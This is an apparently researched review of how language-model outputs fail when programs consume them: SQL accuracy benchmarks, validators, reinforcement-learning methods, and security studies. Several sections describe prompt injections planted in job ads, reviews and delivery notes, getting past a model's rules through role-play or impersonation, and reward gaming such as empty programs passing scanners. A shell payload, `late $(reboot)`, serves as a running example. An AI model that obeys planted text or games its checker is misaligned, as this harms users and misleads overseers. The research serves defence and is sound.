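Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested a similar option for tool calls. Three small Qwen3 models had to choose one of ten tools, or "None" if no tool suited the request, in English and Korean. Compared with free answers, a mask that allowed only the tool names and "None" clearly reduced the share of correct "None" answers in four of the six model-language combinations, by up to 29.5 points. It raised the share of correct tool choices in all six. Part of the drop in correct "None" answers came from cutting the answer to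 one line. For the smallest model in Korean, that limit lowered the share by 20.0 points, and the mask then raised it by 19.5. These results don't contradict the proof about masking, because Lee also accepted free answers that contained "None" within a sentence, which the mask would have blocked.

Larger models have the same difficulty with database questions. In *PremiseSQL*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 1,800 flawed questions, along with the sound questions they were based on. One flawed question asks for the "person with id 5" in a database that has no table of persons, and a model may assume, without saying so, that "person" means an actor. The output had a field for the SQL query, which could be `null`, and one for an explanation. The table shows averages across the models, in per cent.

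| Prompt | Flaw recognised | SQL written for the sound question |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 31.9 | 98.8 |
| "The question may contain errors" | 67.2 | 90.3 |
| "The question is flawed" | 93.1 | 52.3 |

The quoted warnings paraphrase the longer prompts. Without a warning, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised the most flaws, at 49.2%, and GPT-6.1 Sol recognised 41.7%. With the milder warning, the models noticed 97% of self-contradictory questions but only 24% of ambiguous ones. Lin and colleagues created most of the flaws by rewriting sound questions, so real users' mistakes may be easier or harder to spot.

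### Queries that run but answer the wrong question

A database returns an error if a query names a column that doesn't exist, but it returns rows as usual if the query filters by the wrong date. *ESQ-Bench* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) measured how often queries run but return the wrong rows, using 550 questions and artificial company databases. Among the queries by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that ran, 12.6% returned the wrong rows on databases with ten tables. The share rose to 25.1% with around 50 tables and 31.3% with around 170.

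Newer models still make such mistakes. *FlinkEval* (2026) covers SQL for continuous streams of data, such as incoming orders. Its judging procedure accepted 65% to 80% of the statements from each of four leading models, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6-Astra had the highest rates. GPT-6-Astra's rate fell from 83.3% on the lowest of three request tiers to 66.0% on the highest. The rejected statements may include some that didn't run, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those from *ESQ-Bench*.

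Some reported scores overstate the problem. In *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (Lageweg, Goes and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Sol answered only 10% of the English questions correctly, even when given the right tables. But for 17% to 53% of the questions, depending on the model and language, the query selected the right data and returned the right numbers, and failed only because its columns differed from the expected ones. Measured by the data selected, GPT-6 Sol got about 70% of the questions entirely right. The reference queries can also be wrong. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) used a human audit to estimate that 17.5% of its 508 questions had a defective reference query.

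A feedback loop can't help when the database reports no error. In *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026), Qwen2.5-Coder 32B still got 672 of 1,534 answers wrong after such a loop, and 640 of the wrong queries ran normally. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026) similarly found that feedback fixed nearly all the errors that stopped a query, apart from timeouts, but none of the errors in meaning.

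In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, 129 of 288 errors in meaning were wrong filters and 44 were wrong joins between tables. A model may also err because it needs information that the database doesn't contain. In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) asked three models 99 questions about a retailer's data. One table recorded the stock of every product each day. Without further guidance, the models often added the daily figures together, which made the total roughly 1,000 times too large.

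The models answered between 45.5% and 50.5% of the questions correctly when the prompt contained only the database's structure. Adding a short document that explained the retailer's terms and data conventions raised this to about 68% for all three. Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, which sells software for managing such definitions, but the comparison is fair because each model answered the same questions with and without the document. The developer or the system owner should write down what "sales" or "in stock" means, because the provider cannot know.

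### Which wrong values a check can catch

A validator needs something to compare the value with. For some of these errors, another record exists, but others can be checked only against the source text or with the person who made the request.

| Wrong value | What would reveal it | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund above the order's price | The order record | Developer or system owner |
| Stock total 1,000 times too large | Yesterday's total | Developer or system owner |
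| Missing second call | The user's request | Developer or provider |
| Age range miscopied from a meeting | The transcript | Developer or provider |
| Query with a plausible but wrong filter | What the user meant | The user |
| Sentiment of a call nobody transcribed | No record of the call's content | Nobody |

A check that compares an output's fields with each other can miss wrong values. Lijin's *Structured Outputs Create False Confidence* describes a receipt for 0.46 units of bananas at 0.69 per unit, for a total of 0.32. With OpenAI's structured outputs, GPT-5.2 returned a quantity of 1 and a price of 0.32. A validator that multiplied the two would get the correct total and accept the output, although both numbers are wrong. Comparing the price with a price list would reveal the mistake. Lijin blames the structured mode. A request without it produced the correct answer, but that request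 also asked the model to explain its reasoning, and Lijin's company makes a competing parser.

When the source is text, the developer's code can search it for the value. This search would catch "25 to 35" if 25 appears nowhere in the transcript, but not if someone mentions 25 in another context. A program that receives the value without the transcript can't run even this check.

A query's answer is harder to check, because the user usually doesn't already know it. The application can show how it interpreted the question, for example "orders placed in November, excluding cancelled ones", and a user who meant delivered orders may notice the difference. For this description to be reliable, code should derive it from the query itself, since a model's summary could describe the intended query instead of the one that ran.

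The only useful check for the missing call transcript comes before the model runs. The developer's code can detect that the transcript is empty, set the sentiment to "unknown" and leave that field out of the model's schema. If the model fills in the sentiment instead, a manager who later reads "frustrated" in the customer's record can't tell whether it came from a real conversation.

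## Experiments on training models for the programs that read them

Masks, validators and sandboxes all work with a finished model, and some wrong values get past all of them. Training changes what the model tends to generate. It can target output that fits the schema, correct values, or text that does no damage in the receiving program. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. The refund of 480.00 fits its schema but is for the wrong amount, and a refund for the right amount can still do damage if its reason is `late $(reboot)`.

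### A validator as the source of reward

In reinforcement learning, a model generates several answers to a task, a program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) used a schema validator as one of the scorers. Fine-tuning is simpler, but it needs correct outputs for the model to imitate, and they couldn't produce enough valid JSON for complicated schemas. A validator avoids this problem because it can score whatever the model generates.

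They collected 40,706 schemas from public sources and set aside 3,746 for testing. For each training task the model generated K answers, and the software computed an advantage for each answer, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

```text
advantage of answer i = reward of i − average reward of the other K − 1 answers
```

If four answers have rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the first has an advantage of about 0.67 and the last about −0.67. If all four fail with a reward of 0, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. This happens often with a validator that only passes or fails outputs, because one missing bracket makes the whole output fail. Lu and colleagues therefore gave partial credit for the share of correct tokens. They also let the model write comments about the structure next to the fields, and the validator ignored these comments.

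The table shows the percentage of test tasks on which the output passed.

| Model | Complex schemas | Rules in field descriptions | Special characters | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3 | 33.1 | 12.0 | 36.5 |
| The same, fine-tuned on examples | 74.6 | 46.6 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| The same, with reinforcement learning | 90.5 | 78.7 | 69.9 | 79.7 |
| GPT-4o | 84.5 | 61.6 | 37.1 | 61.1 |

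Lu and colleagues didn't compare their method with a mask, which could probably have handled many of the complex schemas without any training. The other two columns include work that a mask can't do. In the special-character tasks, the model had to copy a string full of backslashes and quotation marks so that a parser would recover the exact original. A mask ensures that the string parses, but two backslashes and four both parse and stand for different text. In one task with a rule in the description, the model had to write "penguin dog cat" in base64, an encoding that uses only letters, digits and a few symbols. A mask can limit the output to those characters but can't determine which ones are correct.

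A smaller test on Llama 3.2 3B measured the parts of the method separately. Before this training, the model passed 28.5% of the tasks. Short training with a pass-or-fail reward raised this to 31.2%. Adding partial credit raised it to 35.6%, while adding the comments instead raised it to 44.9%. Letting the model reason in comments helped more than partial credit did, which fits Banerjee and colleagues' argument about grammars that allow only the answer.

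On a public benchmark of function calls, reinforcement learning led to a higher score than fine-tuning on examples for the 8B model (70.1% against 52.7%) but a lower one for the 3B model (57.0% against 64.1%). When no available tool suited the request, the 3B model correctly made no call 73.3% of the time before training and only 45.0% after reinforcement learning. Part of this drop occurred because the untrained model often failed to produce any valid call, which counts as success on this measure. A shop would still want to check whether its newly trained assistant makes unneeded calls, such as issuing a refund when a customer asks about opening hours.

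Because the validator checks only the schema, this reward can't teach the model to find the right amount.

### Training on values from spreadsheets

Training a model to output correct values requires examples that contain them. *STAGE* (Ahn, Son and Yu, 2026) took the values from spreadsheets. A language model wrote a report around each table and proposed a schema and a JSON object with values from the table. A program then discarded any example with a value that didn't appear in the table. This produced 18,560 training examples and 851 test examples. The table shows Qwen3 4B's results on the test examples, in per cent.

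| Model | Fits the schema | Values correct | Whole output correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 92.1 | 69.1 | 38.4 |
| Untrained, with a grammar | 95.2 | 66.9 | 34.3 |
| Trained | 98.2 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| Trained, with a grammar | 94.1 | 88.5 | 74.5 |

The first two rows cover only the 798 schemas that XGrammar could process. On all 851, the untrained model got 38.0% of outputs entirely right and 68.8% of values right, so training raised those scores by 36 and 22 percentage points. The grammar alone raised the fit score by three points and slightly lowered the other two scores.

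Ahn and colleagues explain that a grammar can only remove tokens and can't supply a value the model lacks. This explains why there was no gain, but not why there was a loss, since an exact mask never makes a correct, permitted answer less likely. One of the proof's conditions must have failed. For example, the scorer ignored the order of fields, so a grammar that fixes the order would block some answers the scorer accepts. XGrammar's masks are also inexact for many schema features, as Geng and colleagues found.

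The training and test examples came from the same pipeline, and the gains on real documents were smaller. On 194 business and government documents, the share of Qwen3 4B's outputs that fit the schema rose from 78.0% to 84.9%, but the share of correct values fell from 39.1% to 34.5%. (These documents come from ExtractBench, a benchmark unrelated to the one by Ferguson and colleagues.) On advertising invoices, the trained model always fit the schema but tended to cut long lists of items short. Ahn and colleagues suspect that the training reports were too short and contained too few repeated records. The weaker Qwen2.5 3B improved on the invoices in both respects.

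They also point out that no field in the training data was empty, so the model never practiced writing `null` when a document doesn't give a value. An assistant trained this way might well get worse at the test case from Usman's tests with the missing call transcript, where the right answer was that nobody knows.

Their filter can accept wrong amounts. It removes punctuation from the table and the JSON, joins the remaining characters, and accepts a value that occurs anywhere in the table's text. If it also removes decimal points, as the description implies, 48.00 in the table becomes 4800, which contains 480, so an example with a refund of 480 would pass. The filter also doesn't check whether a value is in the right field.

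### Code that is safe and still works

A database query or shell script written by a model can directly harm the program that receives it. Researchers who train models to avoid this usually use ordinary programming tasks, where the flaws include building a query by joining strings together.

Earlier training methods made code safer partly by making it worse, according to Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*. An empty program has no vulnerabilities, so a reward for security alone can favour code that does nothing. Their method, SecCoderX, compares each new program with the one the model wrote for the same task before training:

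```text
total = format + security + length
        + security × length × (1 + similarity)
```

The security term is 2 if a second model finds no flaw in the program and 0 otherwise. The length term is 1 if the program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original, and falls to −2 if its length is far outside that range. The similarity term ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the program's structure matches the original's.

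| Program | Format | Security | Length | Last term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original, with its flaw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| An empty program | 1 | 2 | −2 | −4 | −3 |
| A repaired version, similarity 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3.6 | 7.6 |

Wu and colleagues tested this on three open models and two security benchmarks. The table gives the averages for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. The last column counts a program's functional score only if the program is safe.

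| Training | Safe | Works | Safe and works |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 | 57.3 | 32.5 |
| ProSec | 48.3 | 37.2 | 20.5 |
| SafeCoder | 43.7 | 40.4 | 20.2 |
| SecCoderX | 54.0 | 56.3 | 35.8 |

After training with either of the two older methods, the model wrote less code that was both safe and usable than it had before. SecCoderX raised the combined score by 3.4 points, or about 10% in relative terms, but 46% of the programs were still unsafe. One of the benchmarks doesn't test whether code works, so Wu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge that.

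Across four test sets, about 41% of the programs flagged by the model that searches for flaws were safe, and the model missed about 19% of the unsafe ones. It did better when Wu and colleagues told it which type of flaw to look for. They knew the type because they had written each training task to provoke a particular flaw. Conventional scanning programs need no training, but Wu and colleagues found them slower and less accurate, and many work only on code that compiles.

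*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the reward to the particular tokens that matter for security, instead of to the whole program, and reports substantially fewer vulnerabilities on several benchmarks. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) combines a reward for working code with one for security. Its security scanner, Bandit, found no problems anywhere in the small evaluation, so the results couldn't show whether the security reward had any effect.

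### Instructions hidden in data

In the shop, dangerous output may start with a line in the delivery notes. Several developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of whose instructions count when they conflict. OpenAI ranks its own system message first, then the developer, the user, and finally data returned by tools. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Starting with the highest rank, it narrows the set of acceptable responses:

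```text
B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i    if at least one response is in both sets
B_i = B_(i−1)          otherwise
```

B_i is the set of responses still acceptable after rank i, and C_i is the set that satisfies the instructions from rank i. Suppose the developer has stated that a refund may not exceed the order's price, and the notes contain an instruction to refund 480.00 on an order of 48.00. No response satisfies both, so under the rule the model disregards the notes. If the developer never stated a limit, the notes conflict with nothing, and on a literal reading the model should follow them.

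Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini on simple tasks with a rule such as "output must be valid JSON" or "never reveal this PIN". A second model wrote messages designed to make it break the rule, testing and revising each one, and a short Python program scored the response. In some tasks, the developer said that a password wasn't confidential, and refusing to reveal it counted as a failure. Without these tasks, the model learned to refuse too much, and its helpfulness score on safety-related conversations was 0.61 instead of 0.77.

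Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's own set of prompt injections, it rose from 44% to 100%, though the prompts in this set don't adapt to the model. On a public set that also covers injections in tool output, it rose only from 88% to 91%. General quality fell slightly, with the model's answers beating those of an older OpenAI model in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%.

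In the more demanding test, 127 paid attackers could refine their attempts, with a bounty of usually 510 dollars for each combination of model and task type. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model, 11.7% against the trained one, and 7.1% when a second copy of the trained model also checked each response. Guo and colleagues then trained another model to attack the trained one. The attacking model's success rate started low and rose as it trained, though more slowly when the second copy checked responses.

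According to *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), a model can break the hierarchy by missing an instruction, by ranking it wrongly, or by reasoning correctly and then contradicting that reasoning in its response. Training on more conflicts may teach the ranking, but it may not help a model that overlooks the shop's refund limit because the developer stated it fifty messages earlier.

### Judging a response by its consequences

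OpenAI trained its older models to refuse requests that seemed malicious. For GPT-5 it used safe-completions, a method that judges the response. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, multiply two scores between 0 and 1:

```text
reward = helpfulness × safety
```

A detailed answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety of 0.2 scores 0.18 (0.9 × 0.2), while a more general answer with a helpfulness of 0.6 and a safety of 1 scores 0.6. In the paper's example, someone asks for the exact current and wiring to ignite a firework charge from a distance. The older model o3 gives full details when the question sounds technical and refuses when it sounds suspicious, although both versions ask for the same facts. GPT-5 withholds the details but points to safety standards and manufacturers' data.

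In a controlled comparison, human reviewers rated 90% of responses safe with the new method and 87% with refusal training. They found the new method's response more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%. The remaining mistakes were also milder. Among unsafe responses to questions about dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's were of moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, though those two models differ in many other ways.

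Harm here means what a person could do with the text. Both scores depend only on the prompt and the final response, and the reward has no term for a receiving program. A grader that interprets `late $(reboot)` as a customer's complaint has no basis for marking it down. The same formula could account for a receiving program if the training software ran the output in a sandbox and based the safety score on what happened there, but Yuan and colleagues didn't do this.

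### What OpenAI's published rules cover

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. *Introducing the Model Spec*, from May 2024, lists supporting the different needs of interactive chat and programmatic use as a default. In the full text from that year, which DaoCloud's *Large Language Model Spec* reproduces, a message can carry a `recipient` field naming a function or tool, and a developer can set whether the conversation is interactive. The model therefore has the name `issue_refund`, but the name doesn't show that the application pastes the refund reason into a shell command.

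The rule about programmatic use has little force. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, notes that it is only a guideline, one level below the rule about avoiding formatting errors. The Spec also says that models acting on a user's behalf should fill in missing details while controlling side effects in the real world, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). This is closer to the refund problem, because an amount the customer never mentioned is a missing detail, and filling it in has a side effect.

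Developers can't tell from a published rule how often a model follows it. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) report that later GPT-5 models have compliance rates in the mid-to-high 80s per cent on OpenAI's own tests of its Model Spec. Those tests don't yet cover models acting as agents, when most tool calls occur.

No published experiment seems to have varied only what a model is told about where its output will go and measured the effect. The closest evidence is Le's finding that renaming a field can change the values a model writes. This suggests that a description such as "shown on a web page" would have some effect, but it doesn't show whether the output would improve.

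### Reasons to train for the receiving program

The right amount for a partial refund depends on the customer's message, which the model has in its context when it writes the call. Better training on the values in the call can therefore reduce mistakes that a validator with only the order record can't detect.

Training also helps applications that have no validator, such as one copied from OpenAI's horoscope example. A provider can improve the model once and all of these applications benefit, even if their developers have never considered the problem.

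The benefit of training to a shop that has a validator depends on what the training rewarded. Suppose an assistant makes 10,000 refund calls, 200 of them wrong, and the validator catches 180. Training that rewarded passing the validator's rules might halve the errors those rules detect. The assistant would then make 110 wrong calls and the validator would catch 90, so 20 wrong refunds would still go out. The shop would save some retries and staff time. Training on correct amounts, with a method like STAGE's, could also reduce the 20.

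### Escaping for an unknown destination

A provider might train a model to make its text harmless to databases by doubling apostrophes, which is how SQL represents an apostrophe inside a string. When a customer called O'Brien complains, the model writes O''Brien in the `reason` field. An application that pastes the text into a query will store the name correctly, but one that uses a parameterised query, as it should, will store both apostrophes, and a later search for O'Brien will find nothing. Web pages have the same problem. If the model writes `&amp;` for an ampersand and the application encodes the text again, the page's code will contain `Marks &amp;amp; Spencer` and customers will see `Marks &amp; Spencer` on the screen.

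So training a model to escape its output would damage data in applications whose developers already handle that output properly. Dropping suspicious text can also remove legitimate content. For example, a software company's customer may have good reason to write `$(reboot)` in a complaint about a script.

Telling the model where each field goes is useful mainly when the developer can't change the receiving program, for instance an old stock system that belongs to a supplier. A developer who knows that their own application pastes `reason` into a shell command can repair the command, which protects against every string from any model.

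The objection is much weaker when the model writes the whole program. A coding model that writes both the query and the code around it can check whether a value passes through a parameter, and can write the code to use one. Secure-code training suits coding agents better than a shop's assistant, which fills in three fields and has no access to the code behind them.

### Low failure rates and attackers

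A lower failure rate is an improvement against ordinary mistakes, but an attacker can keep trying. In Guo and colleagues' test with paid attackers, training cut the success rate for each attempt from 1.5% to 0.4%. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts against the trained model would be 1 − 0.996^500, or about 87%. Real attempts aren't independent, since no attack works on some tasks and people learn from their failures, but the calculation shows why a small success rate offers little protection when an attacker can easily try again. A refund cap in the payment service applies to every attempt, so repeated attempts don't make it less effective.

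Training still makes attacks slower and more laborious, which gives staff more time to notice them. The paid attackers succeeded less often against the trained model than against the original, and averaged 52 attempts per task instead of 33.

Better models may also lead developers to remove their own checks. OpenAI's statement that format needs no validation already creates this risk, and Guo and colleagues' results could encourage the same mistake. On fixed tests, simple extra defences helped the original model, but they gave the trained model small gains and a larger loss of capability, and some made it less robust. A developer who looked only at those tests would remove the checking copy, which helped against both the paid attackers and the trained one. Nobody seems to have measured whether developers drop checks when a model improves. A limit in the payment service would remain even if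 they did, because the application's developer can't remove it.

### When the model learns the checker

A model trained on a checker's reward learns to produce whatever the checker accepts. An empty program passes a scanner, a model that always refuses passes a test for leaked passwords, and a made-up sentiment passes a schema with three permitted values. When Wu and colleagues removed the reward for keeping the program's structure, the code scored 2 points higher on the benchmarks' measure of safety but 5.6 points lower on functionality.

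SecCoderX's penalty for short programs and Guo and colleagues' tasks in which refusing is wrong each block a particular shortcut, but each depends on someone anticipating that shortcut. A more general remedy is to reward the effect of the model's output. For the shop, the training software could run each call on a copy of the payment system and compare the customer's balance with the correct one. A program not used in training should then measure the result, because a model that has learned one checker's weaknesses will score well on that checker.

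Training carried over to new situations better in some of these studies than in others. Guo and colleagues trained a model only on tasks that a Python program can score, yet it also improved from 83% to 95% in longer conversations with conflicts between the developer and the user. It stayed at 86% on conflicts between the system message and the developer. When Ahn and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on a public set of function calls and then tested it on their reports, its value accuracy fell by 34.5 points and the share of its outputs that fit the schema fell by 47.9 points.

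The training method matters too. Lu and colleagues' 8B model scored 85.6% on a set of maths problems with answers in JSON. It scored 63.8% after fine-tuning on examples and 88.0% after reinforcement learning. A provider that trains a model for databases and shells would also have to test it on other tasks.

### An experiment with known destinations

Researchers could test the main question with the shop's refund tool and several versions of the program behind it. One version would store the refund reason through a parameterised query, one would display it on a web page with proper encoding, and one would paste it into a shell command. All versions would run in a sandbox, and the model would get the same requests with each version, some ordinary and some with injected text.

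For every request, the tool's description would give the true destination, a false one or none. Comparing these conditions would show whether the description changes the output and whether the model relies on it too much. For example, a model that doubles apostrophes because the description wrongly mentions pasted SQL would corrupt the record.

The researchers would run two copies of a model through this test, one trained with a reward based on effects in the sandbox and the other trained for an equal amount on unrelated tasks. The test should include receiving programs that neither copy encountered in training, such as a spreadsheet that runs text beginning with an equals sign as a formula. The researchers would score each run separately on damage to the receiving program, whether the stored text matches what the customer wrote, and whether the refund is correct, because a combined score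 could hide that a model avoided damage by leaving the field blank.

Half the runs would use a validator and parameterised queries, and half would use neither. If training helps only in the unprotected half, its value is in compensating for careless developers. If it also reduces wrong refunds in the protected half, every developer has a reason to want it. Each group needs about 4,700 runs to distinguish a damage rate of 1% from one of 0.5% by the usual statistical standards, which is practical in a sandbox. Attackers who adapt to each copy of the model would need a separate test, because a rate measured on fixed attacks doesn't predict how well the model resists adaptive ones.

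Measuring the effect on developers requires human participants. Researchers could ask two groups of programmers to build the refund tool, tell only one group that the model has had this training, and count how many programmers in each group write code to check the refund amount against the order.

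## Vulnerabilities found in applications that run model output

In 2023, a developer could connect a chatbot to a database with a few lines of LangChain code, and LangChain would run the SQL query that the model wrote for each question. Pedro and colleagues gave such a chatbot commands instead of questions. Their test application was a website for job advertisements, and the chatbot's database account could read and change every table.

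When asked, a chatbot using LangChain's default instructions deleted the table of users, changed another person's phone number and listed everyone's contact details. Each attack worked in all 30 attempts. The attacker didn't need to know SQL, because the model translated plain English requests into SQL.

Stricter instructions gave little protection. Pedro and colleagues told the model never to change data and to show users only their own records, then got around both rules by asking it to play a different role or by claiming to be someone else. They also hid instructions in a job advertisement, which the chatbot read when another user asked about vacancies. In one attack, the chatbot replaced that user's email address with the attacker's, then answered the question about jobs as usual. The new address could have let the attacker reset the user's password.

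The 2023 version of the study by Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues proposed restricting database permissions, rewriting queries, screening the results with a second model, and putting the user's data in the prompt so that the model needs no query. The final version, *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (2025), left permissions out of its LangChain extension because a framework can't set them, though whoever runs the database can. It replaced them with a program that lets through only queries that read data. The program stopped the same four attacks as a read-only database role and took 0.7 milliseconds per query. The second model caught 99.55% of 1,120 malicious texts, missing about five, and flagged none of 150 harmless ones.

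They also hired two security analysts to attack five open-source applications, each spending up to three hours per application. The analysts succeeded in 22 of the 23 possible combinations of application, model and attack type. Limits in the applications' code had ruled out some other attacks. Dataherald refused any query that would change data, and Na2SQL ran only one query per question, which prevented attacks that need several. Five applications are too few to estimate how common the flaw is, and two of them came from the same repository.

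### Other web flaws

Receiving programs may also take commands in languages other than SQL. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) extends the pattern to seven other well-known web flaws and cites documented cases for some of them. On DeepSeek's chat page, a browser could run code in the model's reply with access to the user's session. In another application, the developer passed the model's reply to a template engine, a program that assembles web pages, and the engine executed part of the reply as code.

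The case closest to the refund example is a chatbot that looked up orders by number. It didn't check whether the person asking owned the order, and the numbers followed a predictable pattern. The person who reported the flaw obtained other customers' email addresses and shipping details. An ordinary web form without that check would have had the same flaw. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the model usually gives an attacker a new way to reach an existing vulnerability rather than creating one.

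They tested only one type of flaw experimentally, server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to contact an address the attacker can't reach directly. The shop's assistant could have this flaw if it fetched parcel-tracking pages from addresses supplied by the model.

The test application was a concert website with an assistant that could fetch any web address, because any check on the address was deliberately left out. The same machine ran an administrative service that listed and deleted users and accepted requests only from that machine. The table shows how many of ten attempts succeeded in April 2026. In the last column, the attacker planted instructions in a concert review, and the assistant's own instructions included a list of permitted addresses.

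| Model | Find an open port | Read user records | Change or delete records | Change records, empty reply | Planted review, with address list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
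| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The list of addresses, along with an instruction to refuse all others, stopped every direct attack on all seven models, but it didn't stop the planted review on Llama. Without the list, planted reviews had succeeded six times out of ten on Llama and five times out of ten on GPT-oss. When Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian added the list, they also added a false announcement to the planted text that the list now included the forbidden address. This stronger attack may explain the increase on Llama, which they attribute to the list.

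The zeros for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are weaker evidence than they look, because all ten attempts took place in one conversation and a model that has refused once may keep refusing. Opus's refusals became shorter as the conversation went on. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also didn't refine their attacks for the models that resisted.

Their main recommendation, which they didn't test, is to let the model supply only an event number and have the application's code build the address. The network can also block requests to internal addresses. Neither measure depends on which model the developer uses. Developers may have to write these checks themselves, because the researchers found only one ready-made validator in Guardrails AI, a popular library, that clearly fitted their cases, and it was for SQL.

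### Scanning public code

A scanner can search the source code of many applications for places where model output reaches a function that executes it, while an attack on a running application tests only that application. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) built a scanner called LLMSmith, described in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*. LLMSmith looks for chains of calls that start at a function offered to developers and end at one that runs text as code.

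Researchers found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, and nearly all of them let an attacker run code on the application's server. Most of the frameworks executed the model's code without checking it. PandasAI restricted what the code could do, but the researchers got around the restrictions. Auto-GPT was the only framework where they found no vulnerability, because it ran generated code in a separate container. Other researchers had earlier found a way out of that container.

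The researchers then attacked 51 applications and succeeded against 17. In 14 of these, an attacker could take lasting control of the server. The other 34 weren't necessarily secure, since 13 didn't work properly and 10 couldn't run code at all. Only two had protection that stopped the attack, and both ran the generated code in the user's browser instead of on the server. The researchers chose applications that used vulnerable functions or had descriptions similar to those that did, so 17 out of 51 isn't the share of all applications with such flaws.

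He, Wang and colleagues scanned far more code in *TaintP2X*, presented in April 2026. Their program marks model output as untrusted and follows it through the source code to any of 236 functions that run commands, open files, query databases or contact other machines. A language model then discards paths that an attacker can't influence or that the developer has already protected.

The scan covered 4,772 GitHub repositories with at least 50 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, out of 41,266 that contained both a call to a model and a dangerous function. It found 101 paths in 75 projects. Of these, 74 led to functions that run code or commands, 15 to files, 9 to network requests, 2 to emails and 1 to a database query.

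| Study | What it examined | What it found | Response from maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedro and colleagues | 5 applications | Flaws in all 5 | None by publication |
| Liu and colleagues | 11 frameworks | 20 flaws | 17 confirmed |
| He and colleagues | 4,772 projects | 101 paths in 75 projects | 40 reported, 7 confirmed, 5 fixed |

The 75 projects make up 1.6% of those scanned, but the true share with such flaws could be higher or lower. The scanner missed eight of 35 known vulnerabilities in one test, and 36 of its 114 warnings were false in another evaluation. It analyzes only Python code and can't scan commercial applications whose code is private.

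Two of the flaws occurred in projects whose developers had tried to check the output. A component of ComfyUI, a tool for building AI workflows, blocked a list of dangerous Python functions before running generated code, but the list omitted other functions that can write files. The coding tool gpt-engineer added its working folder to the start of every file path before the operating system worked out where the path led, so a path could start in the permitted folder and end outside it.

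### How rare and how serious

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, collected 2,888 published vulnerability records for 230 open-source components used in AI software. Five researchers read the records, and only 41 described an attack that depended on the model. In 20 of these, a program ran code or expressions that the model had written. The others involved database queries (seven), tool calls (seven), displaying the model's output (four) and parsing it (three).

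Most recorded flaws in AI software are therefore ordinary ones, such as a web interface that lets a visitor read the wrong file. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), a study of GitHub's security advisories, also finds that established types of weakness dominate. But in Ma and colleagues' comparison, 21 of the 41 flaws that needed a model were rated "critical", the highest severity, which is a larger share than in any other group. The components they studied came from a platform that pays people to report flaws, and the payments may have led those people to look for the most serious ones.

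One of the three parsing flaws was in vLLM, a program that many organisations use to serve models, in the code that extracts tool calls from the model's raw text. This code runs before the application receives the call, so an application developer's validator would run too late to stop the attack. Only those who maintain or run the serving software can deal with a flaw there.

These counts don't measure how often attackers have exploited the flaws. Researchers carried out the attacks, some on test systems and others on applications open to the public, and a vulnerability record describes what an attacker could do. Measuring actual attacks would require logs from the organisations that run the software.

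### Invented package names

Attackers' behaviour is easier to observe when a model invents the name of a software package. Developers install packages of ready-made code from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a model writes code that needs a nonexistent package, an attacker can register the name and upload harmful code under it. When a model next suggests that name, any developer or agent that installs the package downloads the attacker's code. This attack is called slopsquatting.

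One invented package name, `react-codeshift`, spread without any attacker. According to the security company Aikido, a model had probably merged the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. The name first appeared in a set of 47 model-written instruction files for coding agents. TechTarget's *Slopsquatting explained* reports that by January 2026 it had reached 237 repositories and agents were trying to install it every day. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, registered the name before an attacker could.

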